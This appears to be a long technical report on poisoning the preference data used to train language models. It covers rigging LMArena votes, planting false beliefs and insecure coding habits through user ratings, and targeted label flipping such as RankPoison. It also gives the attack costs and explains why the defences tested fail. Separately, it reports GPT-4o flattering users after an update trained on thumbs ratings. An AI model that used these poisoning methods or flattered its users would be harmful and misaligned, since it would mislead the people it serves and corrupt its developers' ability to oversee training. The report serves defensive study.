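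The two methods would affect any preference dataset built from the votes in different ways. An attacker who abstains unless the target appears adds a few hundred or a few thousand false comparisons, all about the target. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena shared with each company the battles that included its own model's answers, so all of these comparisons would be available to the target's developer. For example, voting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into first place would have added 3,127 false votes to 47,703 genuine ones, making about 6% of its record false. An attacker who votes in every battle adds far more false comparisons but spreads them more thinly. The 20,000 votes in Min and colleagues' main simulation would be a little over 1% of the whole collection. Neither team trained a reward model on the rigged votes, so their effect on training can only be inferred.

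### What the defences add to the attacker's cost

Huang and colleagues judged defences by how much money they cost the attacker, on the ground that a determined attacker with enough money could always hire real people to vote. They wrote the total cost as

$$c = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N \, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions (votes, or battles started), $m$ is the number of actions the site allows per account, and $\lceil N/m \rceil$ is the number of accounts the attacker needs, rounded up. The three costs are those of one account, one action and the classifier. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, at most $440 for 200 prompts.

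When Huang and colleagues described the attack in 2025, Arena already had bot protection from the web-security firm Cloudflare, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

| Defence | What it costs the attacker | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot protection | Software or people that can pass as ordinary visitors | Hired people pass it |
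| Login | An email address, phone number or social media profile for every account | Honest visitors may vote differently once they lose their anonymity |
| Rate limits | More accounts for the same number of votes | A strict limit also stops keen honest users |
| A CAPTCHA for each vote | A fee per action to a solving service | The fee has to add up over many actions to matter |
| Rejecting repeated prompts | About $2.20 per action for a new classifier | Fails if the attacker can recognise a model on any prompt |

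Rate limits are harder to evade when users must log in. With a hypothetical limit of 100 battles per account, an attacker who wanted to lift the fifth-placed model by one place would need 180 accounts, each with its own phone number or email address. Without required logins, the site has to limit battles by internet address, and addresses are easier to replace.

Rejecting repeated prompts may add little to an attacker's costs, because Min and colleagues' results suggest that one classifier can also identify models from their replies to new prompts. They trained a single classifier on replies to 4,000 prompts per model, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. On prompts it had never seen, it picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time, and the attack still raised the target's rank. If each new prompt needed its own classifier, rejecting repeats would be by far the most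 expensive defense for the attacker, raising the cost of the same one-place gain from $440 to $39,600, or $2.20 a battle.

The remaining defence is a statistical test of each user's votes. The site estimates from past votes how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice, and then calculates

$$T(x) = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the user's votes. Unlikely votes make $T$ large. If ordinary users prefer one model to another 69% of the time, a vote for the favourite adds 0.74 and a vote for the underdog adds 2.34. The site then simulates many ordinary users and flags anyone whose $T$ is so high that fewer than 1% of the simulated users reach it.

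This defense catches an attacker who promotes the target model and otherwise votes at random, but it misses one who follows the public leaderboard's ranking in battles that don't include the target. Huang and colleagues proposed that the site publish slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who voted according to them would stand out. Adding more noise improved detection, but it also put more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

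Min and colleagues tried the same test against an attacker who votes in every battle. The attack that uses the voting history was detectable, but when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The attack that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without any normal votes mixed in.

The test also has few votes per user to analyze, because the 1.7 million votes came from about 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 each. An attacker who kept each account to a handful of votes would look much like everyone else. By design, the test also flags about one honest user in 100, or nearly 4,800 people if the site applied it to every voter in that collection.

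A site can instead discard suspicious votes, regardless of who cast them. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discarded any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. The attacker in their main simulation still gained six or seven places, compared with ten without the rule. The rule also removes every honest vote for the model expected to lose those battles, so a preference dataset built from the remaining votes would greatly overstate how much people agree.

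The number of battles an attacker must start also depends on how Arena picks models. Its current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, typically gives public models equal chances of selection but shows new and leading models more often. An attacker promoting a new release, probably the most likely target, would therefore have to start fewer battles than in the simulations.

When Huang and colleagues first published their study in January 2025, the Arena team said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That is somewhat reassuring, but the tests above show that an attacker who imitated ordinary voters would be hard to notice. A company could also try to improve its rank within the rules by testing several private variants and releasing the best.

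### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has said more plainly that it trains on thumbs ratings. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In early May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

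Nothing in that account suggests that bots or coordinated users were involved. People who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer presumably liked it, so their ratings were honest and not contamination in the sense used here. But the episode shows that ratings from ordinary users can help change how a widely used model behaves, and that a company's checks can miss the change before release. An attacker with enough accounts would submit ratings the same way.

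### Planting a false claim with prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis*, by researchers at MIT, describes what such an attacker might do. Users can't write the responses they rate, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. The choice needs to be uncertain because approving a response the model would have given anyway barely changes the model. When asked to choose this way, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, a rate at which an attacker would need about 230 prompts to collect a hundred approved falsehoods.

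The researchers then used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,800 records from a public preference dataset and 200 poisoned records. One test used the false claim that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Before training, the model chose the false statement over a correct one in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the poisoned prompts. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

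The 51% is weak evidence that the model had absorbed the claim, because guessing between two options would give 50%. The model went from favoring the correct answer to choosing at about chance. The 65% is stronger evidence. For comparison, training directly on the false statements, which an ordinary user could not arrange, raised the figure to 97%.

The model adopted false financial news more easily. The untrained model already chose invented headlines, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, in 34% of questions, and training with the same mix of 200 poisoned records in 2,000 raised this to about 81%. With only 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the figure was still 73%. The researchers' explanation is that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share.

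Poisoning had much less effect on both of these topics when the questions were open-ended, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. When asked simply what a wag is, or what the market had done, the model went back to its old answers after training on datasets of up to 5,000 records, even when 40% of the records were poisoned. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000 produced false answers 16% of the time, but no user could expect to supply half of a company's training data.

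The exception was computer code. The researchers rewarded the model for writing code that skips a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training on 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned, the model left out the check in 60% of open-ended coding answers. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts an old one. If so, manipulated ratings could be most dangerous for habits that models already have to some degree, such as careless coding or flattery.

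The training method also made a large difference. With the same 200 poisoned records but DPO instead of KTO, the model chose the false statement about invented entities in 11% of two-option questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that DPO doesn't remove the effect entirely. A developer choosing between methods might reasonably consider the difference, though one pair of settings on one small model is thin evidence for preferring DPO.

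The researchers built the poisoned records themselves to imitate the logs an attacker would leave, and did not run the attack through a live product. They concede that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. One safeguard would be to drop ratings on prompts that dictate what the model should say, since people seldom ask a chatbot to pick at random between two finished sentences and then rate the result. Sampling would also make the attack harder. If a company trains on one rating in every hundred, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned records in the final dataset would have to submit about 10,000. That would take many accounts, which login requirements and rate limits make expensive.

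## How much do careless and machine-made labels harm a reward model?

Careless labels do limited harm to how a reward model ranks responses, as long as the errors are random and plenty of other comparisons cover similar cases. As errors increase, the gaps between the model's scores shrink much faster than its ranking worsens, and a language model trained on such labels gets clearly worse once a fifth or more of them are wrong. The harm from machine-made labels is harder to judge, because a chatbot may be right as often as a hired worker but tends to make its errors in the same direction.

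### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. If carelessness flips 10% of the labels at random, the share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. Flipping 20% lowers the share to 68% and the gap to 0.75. Response A still scores higher in both cases, but by a smaller margin.

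Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the general rule, which can be rearranged to show how far each share moves towards one half:

$$q = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who really prefer A, $\eta$ is the share of labels flipped, and $q$ is the share of labels in the dataset that favor A. Random flips reverse the majority preference only if more than half the labels are flipped.

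| Labels flipped at random | Share for A in the data | Score gap | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to show, with the same confidence, that A is ahead. That number is proportional to $q(1-q)/(q-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$, so it grows slowly at first and then very fast as $q$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

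A careless label does half the damage of a flipped label. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes training on the choices of ordinary chat users, models inattentive users as picking either answer with equal probability, so half of their labels are right by chance. A dataset with 20% careless labels is therefore like one with 10% flipped labels. Xu and Malkin found that 29.4% of answers were useless when they stopped MTurk workers from pasting. If the same share of comparisons were random clicks, the effective flip rate would be about 15%.

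A reward model is usually trained on only one label for each pair of responses, so it has to pool evidence from similar prompts and responses. On a common subject with thousands of comparisons, random errors largely cancel out and the model still learns the right ranking. On a rare subject, they may not. If clean labels favor one side 80% of the time, the majority of nine labels favors the other side about 2% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises this to 13%.

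Flipped labels also compress strong preferences more than weak ones. If everyone agrees that one response is dangerous but 20% of the labels are flipped, the data show 80% agreement, and the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is 1.39. Clean data would give the same gap if a fifth of people honestly disagreed. Wang and colleagues confirmed this effect in a toy test on a single pair, where an ordinary reward model's confidence in the better response settled near $1-\eta$, with $\eta$ the fraction of labels flipped. The size of the gap matters during reinforcement learning because the developer balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a smaller gap, training pushes the language model less strongly away from the dangerous response.

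### Experiments with flipped labels

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In one, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its preferences as correct labels, which let them control the error rate exactly. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model on the full set with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored that model's outputs above its outputs from before DPO. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue.

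Below 30% noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The abstract's statement that a ten-point rise in noise can lower performance by 30 points applies only to this upper range. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the model it started from more than half the time. It did worse than that model only when the labels were random.

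Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and measured the accuracy of reward models trained on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the researchers called the datasets extremely "noise invariant". That measure understates the harm, because random guessing is right half the time. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy but loses three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The worst result, 79%, came from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Most of the other results were much better.

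Shen and colleagues also explained why accuracy held up. Accuracy depends only on whether the preferred response gets the higher score. As expected from the arithmetic, flipping labels mostly made the reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 0.5 without reversing the order of the responses.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test on HH-RLHF and also found that flipped labels reduce a reward model's confidence sooner than its accuracy. It flipped 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of about 160,000 training labels and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters several times each. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, 20% by 2.5 points, 30% by 4.5 points and 50% by 17.4 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped in the smaller model and about 33%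 in the larger one. For an 80–20 question, the arithmetic above puts the halving point at about 22%.

Wang and colleagues used ordinary reward models and ordinary DPO as baselines when testing a training method designed for noisy labels. To test a reward model, they had a language model write 20 responses to a prompt, then asked GPT-5 whether the response the reward model scored highest was better than the language model's default response. To test DPO, they compared the trained model with the same model before DPO. The table gives the percentage of wins with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

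| Base model and data | Picking with a reward model | Training with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |

Flipping 20% of the labels caused a drop of 2 to 9 points, and flipping 40% caused a drop of 10 to 20. In the worst case, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 20 lost to the default response more often than it won, so the developer would have done better without a reward model.

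The data behind the 0% figures already contains wrong labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time, from which Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong. The 50 people Wu recruited on Prolific agreed with them 56.1% of the time. Flipping 20% of a dataset in which 15% of labels are already wrong leaves 29% wrong, because some flips correct an existing error. Experiments on real datasets therefore start partway along the curve that Gao and colleagues drew from zero, and their baselines may already include some of the damage.

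Researchers disagree about whether it matters which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, two of which put most of the errors on pairs of similar quality, and found no significant difference at the same overall rate. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences hurt a reward model. Wu's test was more severe, because it reversed all the closest pairs, while Gao and colleagues only made errors more likely there. If Wu is right, tired but honest annotators, who presumably slip most on close calls, could do more damage than the average flip rate suggests. Whichever is right, an attacker gains an advantage by choosing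 the pairs. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed a small, chosen set of pairs and lowered a reward model's safety score, with almost no effect on its score for ordinary chat.

### Why a developer may not notice

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, and flipped training labels barely lower that accuracy until they are very common. The accuracy is also hard to interpret if the held-back comparisons come from the same contaminated collection. A reward model that agrees with 70% of honest labels will agree with 66% of labels when a tenth of them are flipped, and a developer who sees 66% may conclude that the task is hard.

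Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large groups, and scored the selections with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The advantage over a random pick shrank as more labels were flipped and vanished at 50%. But every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own selections higher scores as the groups grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model used to score the selections has its own errors, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with people.

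Flipping labels also strengthened the correlation between reward scores and response length, from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped, the rank correlation was 0.39. Labels that are right half the time contain no information about length or anything else, so this correlation probably comes from the network and not from the data. This suggests that when labels are uninformative, a reward model may score responses by whatever is easiest to compute.

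Wu could statistically detect flips in as few as 10% of labels, but only by training several models or comparing with a reference known to be clean, and most developers have neither. He also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Manual inspection revealed the bug months after release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

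No public study appears to have retrained a deployed assistant's reward model without the contaminated labels and measured the difference. Outsiders couldn't run one because companies keep the data private. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technical reports for leading models stress the quality of preference data but give little or no detail about the datasets.

The experiments also use small reward models. Wu's larger model had 2 billion parameters, while he puts production reward models at 7 billion to more than 70 billion. It took about twice as many flips to halve the larger model's score gap as the smaller one's, so production models might be even more robust, but two models of different designs can't establish a trend.

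### When the errors agree with one another

Random errors cancel out because they point in different directions, but a chatbot's errors consistently favour certain kinds of answer. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector for machine judgments, draws on research showing that language models favour long answers, varied vocabulary, fluent prose, complicated sentences and a confident tone, even when the content is no better. Workers who consult the same chatbot, or chatbots with similar biases, will therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

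Suppose 80% of people prefer the short answer to a question, but every chatbot the workers consult picks the longer one. If 20% of the labels are machine-made, the share for the short answer falls to 64% and the reward gap to 0.58. At 40%, the share is 48%, and the reward model learns that people prefer the long answer. With the same number of careless clicks instead, the share would be 68% and the short answer would still rank higher. The order reverses once machine-made labels pass 37.5% of the total, or only 17% if the honest split is 60–40. Past that point, collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same workers would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer, as would asking several workers about each pair if they all use the same chatbot.

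The chatbot may also agree with the majority. If it always picks the short answer and supplies 20% of the labels, that answer's share rises from 80% to 84% and the gap from 1.39 to 1.66. A reward model trained on these labels would rank the answers correctly but overstate how much people agree, because the fifth who preferred the long answer count for too little.

How often a chatbot mislabels preferences depends on the task, though on average it seems to do about as well as crowdworkers. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. Crowdworkers' preferences disagreed with the reference judgments 19–37% of the time and machine preferences 15–34%. These error rates alone give no reason to prefer the human labels, but they don't show whether the errors are scattered or all lean towards longer answers, which determines how much harm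 they do.

Some evidence suggests that machine preferences can carry over to a trained model. According to *StoryAlign* (2026), existing reward models were much less accurate when people had preferred a human-written story to a machine-written one than when a machine had written both stories. One explanation it offers is that language models favour machine-written text. The result doesn't show whether the reward models got this preference from machine labels in their training data or from the language models they started as. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) offers more direct evidence, reporting that a biased machine judge passed behavioural traits to a neutral model through preference labels alone.

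### Human and machine labels as training data

Many developers train on machine labels deliberately, largely because human labels are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes the large body of research on machine judges to the cost of preference data. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic's constitution method used a language model's labels for harmlessness and people's labels for helpfulness. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators worked with language models and other tools, and the labels people verified then guided machine labelling on a larger scale.

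In some direct comparisons, machine labels have done better than human ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares two models trained with IPO, a method related to DPO but with a different form of regularization. One was trained on 50,000 of the original human labels in HH-RLHF, and the other on labels assigned to the same dataset by a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In a small test with human judges, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of the comparisons.

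When they used DPO instead, the original labels did better than the probe's, which still clearly beat random ones. The researchers attribute this to DPO's greater sensitivity to noisy labels. Whether human or machine labels work better may therefore depend on the training method.

In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers replaced human labels with a model's wherever the two disagreed, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. DPO produced a bigger improvement with the altered labels than with the originals, and the researchers concluded that the labeling model had corrected more errors than it introduced. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, where the human labels are so noisy that a model could easily be more accurate.

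Win rates can also exaggerate the value of machine labels, because the judge is often a language model. If it scores long, fluent answers higher, it will favour a model trained on labels from a machine with the same bias. The probe study included a human test to check for this. People and the automated judge agreed on the direction of all six comparisons, which is reassuring, but the samples were small.

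These results do not show that covert machine labels are harmless, because none of the experiments tested machine-made labels scattered through a dataset that everyone believes to be human. The researchers chose the models that did the labelling, whereas a worker who cheats uses whatever chatbot is available, with whatever instructions take the least time, so the dataset may mix labels from several models of unknown quality. The developer also loses the human labels that could have exposed biases in the machine-made ones.

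### A few people can supply most of the data

The averages above assume that many annotators share the work, but early preference datasets came from small groups. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, reports that roughly 20 MTurk workers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their contributors. Each worker therefore supplied about 4% on average, or some 6,400 comparisons if the proportion held across the finished dataset of about 160,000.

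Anthropic's researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they expected good writers to be good judges and found writing easier to check. They did not filter workers by label quality, and they measured the 63% agreement between workers and researchers only afterwards. A worker who wrote lively prompts and then labeled at random would probably have been kept.

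One such worker would hardly affect the whole dataset. If 4% of the labels are random clicks, an 80% majority appears as 78.8%, and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.31. The damage could be much greater within a single subject, because these workers also chose what to talk about. If one careless worker supplied half of the comparisons about medication, for example, the same 80% majority would appear there as 65%, with a gap of 0.62. A worker who always favoured the longer answer, or who asked a chatbot, could reverse the majority preference on close questions about that subject.

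The share of contaminated labels also varies more by chance when the group of annotators is small. Suppose each of the 20 workers has a 10% chance of being a cheat. There is about a 12% chance that none is, and about a 13% chance that four or more are, in which case cheats supply at least 16% of the dataset. With thousands of annotators doing equal amounts of work, the share would almost certainly be close to 10%. Estimates of how many crowdworkers cheat, such as those from Prolific and MTurk, are therefore poor predictors of contamination in any single dataset produced by a few people.

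Other datasets relied on somewhat larger groups. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, or 2.5% of the work each if they shared it equally, and *BeaverTails* (2023) describes 70 full-time crowdworkers supplied by one data-labelling company. A large part of the BeaverTails preference rankings became unusable because researchers and annotators disagreed about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question. Annotators who share an employer, a trainer and a set of guidelines can all make the same honest mistake, and like a chatbot's errors, those mistakes don't average out.

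However, small groups are easier to supervise. Anthropic's researchers invited their chosen workers to a shared chat channel, emailed them about pay and problems, and banned a few who produced very poor data. This kind of supervision is impractical with thousands of anonymous accounts. Whether a small group is safer than a large one depends on whether the developer checks the labels.

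## What can an attacker achieve by reversing labels alone?

An attacker who can only reverse labels can turn a reward model against the majority view on a narrow subject by reversing well under 1% of a large dataset, provided they can pick those labels from anywhere in it. By simple arithmetic, an annotator who receives comparisons at random might have to supply more than a third of all the labels to do the same. Most published experiments let the attacker pick from the whole dataset.

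### Four hundred labels in 100,000

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 comparisons, and 1,000 of them concern doses of common medicines. Annotators preferred the cautious answer in 800 of those. An attacker reverses 400 of the 800, so only 40% of the labels on this topic now favour caution. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cautious answer scored 1.39 higher than the alternative before the attack and scores ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 lower after it. The attacker changed only 0.4% of the dataset, and reversing 301 labels would have been enough to make the model favour the less cautious answer.

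Almost all of the attack's effect comes from choosing which labels to flip. If careless annotators had flipped the same 400 labels at random, about four would have been on this topic, and 79.8% of its labels would still favour caution.

The attack would barely change the reward model's overall accuracy on held-back comparisons, which is what the developer usually checks. A model that follows the majority label on this topic agrees with 80% of honest labels before the attack and 20% after it. But the topic makes up only 1% of the held-back comparisons, so overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, say from 70% to 69.4%.

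The example assumes that the model learns about the topic in isolation. A real reward model generalizes across subjects, so thousands of honest comparisons that reward caution elsewhere would counteract the attack. The flipped labels could also make the model reward caution less on related subjects, which the attacker may or may not want.

### Who gets to choose the labels?

An annotator who receives work at random can't pick out 400 comparisons about medicines. They would have to supply more than 37.5% of the dataset to reverse the majority preference on that topic, even if they reversed every cautious label. The threshold is the same for chatbots that all make the same mistake.

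Wu and colleagues point out that about 70 annotators produced the 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in one open safety dataset, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. But if the developer had assigned the work at random, those four could lower the cautious share in the medicine example only from 80% to about 75%.

Some people do see the whole file, such as an employee of the labelling firm or the operator of a training service. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack close to the worked example. The attacker identifies the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of them, so the reward model gives wrong scores on that topic.

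Annotators who choose their own subjects, as Anthropic's did for HH-RLHF, also come closer to this position. Someone who writes prompts about medicines and always prefers the reckless answer adds comparisons instead of reversing them, and would need to add more than 600 to outweigh the honest majority, about a tenth of what each of Anthropic's busiest workers supplied.

### Promoting or demoting one response

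Wu and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on label flipping. Their attacker may reverse a fixed number of labels. In a promotion attack, the attacker tries to maximise the chance that a target outcome scores at least as high as another outcome drawn at random. In a demotion attack, the attacker tries to minimise that chance. A company might promote its own product or demote a rival's.

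Researchers have tested two families of attack. The gradient-based family estimates how much each reversal would change the target response's score once the reward model has trained on the altered labels, and reverses the labels with the largest estimated effect. This takes a lot of computation because it has to account for the whole training process, and it becomes impractical for a large neural network. The rank-by-distance family is much simpler. To promote a response, the attacker reverses the labels of comparisons that similar responses lost, and to demote one, the attacker reverses the labels of comparisons that similar responses won. "Similar" can mean close in the raw data, in the reward model's internal representation, or in score.

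The experiments covered four settings. One used 30,000 question-and-answer pairs with harmlessness labels to train a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The others used simulated robots, Atari video games, and Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products that the researchers converted into comparisons. They deliberately made the reward-model attacks hard by promoting the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

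| Setting | Labels reversed | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon products | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon products | 5% | 100% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Simulated hopping robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated hopping robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |

In the safety setting, 0.3% is only about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the dataset's fairly small set of prompts and responses, which means the same response appears in many comparisons. Reversing the labels on those comparisons determines its score. The 0.3% may not apply to a dataset in which every response appeared once, because the attacker would have fewer direct ways to change a response's score. The researchers also ran this setting only once because of the computation required, and the others five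 times.

They then trained a language model against the poisoned reward models and measured how often it chose a target response. For this test they drew the target at random instead of picking the worst-scoring response. The model chose the target less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels reversed, and 99% of the time with 5% reversed. They did not report results for a language model trained after only 0.3% of labels had changed, so their result at 0.3% applies to the reward model alone.

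The most effective type of attack varied by setting. Gradient-based attacks did better on the simulated robots, while rank-by-distance attacks did clearly better on the Amazon data when the reward model was a neural network. The simplest rank-by-distance attack requires no knowledge of the model, so a malicious annotator could approximate it by eye, voting for anything that resembled the response they wanted to promote.

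In most of the settings, the attacks had little effect on test accuracy, which Wu and colleagues use as their measure of stealth. They add that people disagree so much about preferences that even a drop of more than 10% may not make a developer suspect the data.

### Why removing suspicious labels did not help

Wu and colleagues tried four existing defences, all designed for other kinds of poisoning:

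- a spectral test, which removes comparisons that look statistically unusual;
- Meta-Sift, which also looks for poisoned records to remove;
- a loss test, which trains a model, discards the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again;
- ALIBI, which adds randomness to the labels and then corrects for it statistically.

None of the three defenses that could be run on the safety data had a significant effect, even though the attacker had reversed only 0.3% of the labels. Meta-Sift needed too much repeated training to run at that scale. ALIBI did better on the Amazon data with 10% of labels reversed, where it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped with two of the three robots.

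The medicine example shows why the loss test fails. After the attack, the model expects the incautious answer to win 60% of the time, so each remaining cautious label has a loss of 0.92, and each incautious label, honest or reversed, has a loss of 0.51. Discarding the worst-fitting comparisons would therefore remove the honest cautious labels first and make the attack stronger. Wu and colleagues even gave their loss test an advantage by having it remove one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker was allowed to reverse, a limit that a real developer wouldn't know.

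Two precautions during collection would make it harder for a few annotators to control how a topic is labeled. A developer can spread the work across many annotators so that each supplies a small share, and can collect several labels for each comparison and take the majority. Neither precaution would stop someone who edits the labels after the votes have been counted.

### Making answers longer: RankPoison

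An attacker may want to change a model's general behavior instead of promoting one response. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *RLHFPoison*, is an early study of this kind of attack. Its method, RankPoison, is designed to make a language model write longer answers while leaving its safety training intact. Longer answers cost more because commercial providers usually charge by length.

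RankPoison starts with comparisons in which the preferred response was shorter, so that reversing the label rewards length. It then keeps the quarter of the dataset in which a clean reward model scores the two responses most nearly equal, because reversing those labels does the least damage to what the reward model learns about safety. Of these, it reverses the labels of the pairs that differ most in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

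The researchers applied this to the harmlessness labels in the 330,000-pair dataset and trained a LLaMA-7B model. For comparison, they also reversed 5% of the labels, chosen at random from the pairs in which the shorter response had won.

| Labels | Average answer length (tokens) | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63 | – | 7.4% |
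| 5% reversed, random choice | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed, RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made the language model's answers about a third longer on average, a modest gain for thousands of reversed labels. The reward model changed less than one might expect. It scored the longer of two responses higher 42% of the time before the attack and 50% afterwards, so the attack removed a mild preference for shorter responses without creating a strong preference for longer ones.

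The attack also raised the share of harmful answers by a third. Without the filter for close calls, the average answer grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. With the random choice, the reward model's accuracy at telling the safer response from the more harmful one stayed at 69.9%, yet the language model trained on it produced nearly twice as many harmful answers, which shows how little a reward model's accuracy reveals. The researchers noticed this mismatch but did not explain it.

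Flipping 1% of labels did not lengthen most answers with either method, and RankPoison needed to flip at least 3% to do so. Wu and colleagues succeeded with far fewer flips on closely related data because they targeted one response that appeared in many comparisons. Answer length is a feature of every comparison, and most of the unflipped labels still influence how the reward model scores it.

RankPoison also tried to confine the change to questions containing a common question word. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of prompts without the word. Harmful answers to prompts without the word rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. Reversing labels alone produced a less precise trigger than attackers can plant when they also write the text.

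The filter needs a reward model trained on clean data, which the researchers concede is hard for an attacker to obtain. An attacker might train a rough substitute on a public dataset, but the researchers did not test one.

### Getting the same reward model from fewer flips

An attacker can sometimes get the same effect by reversing fewer labels, because reversed labels are partly interchangeable. In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Kusaka and colleagues worked out when this is possible.

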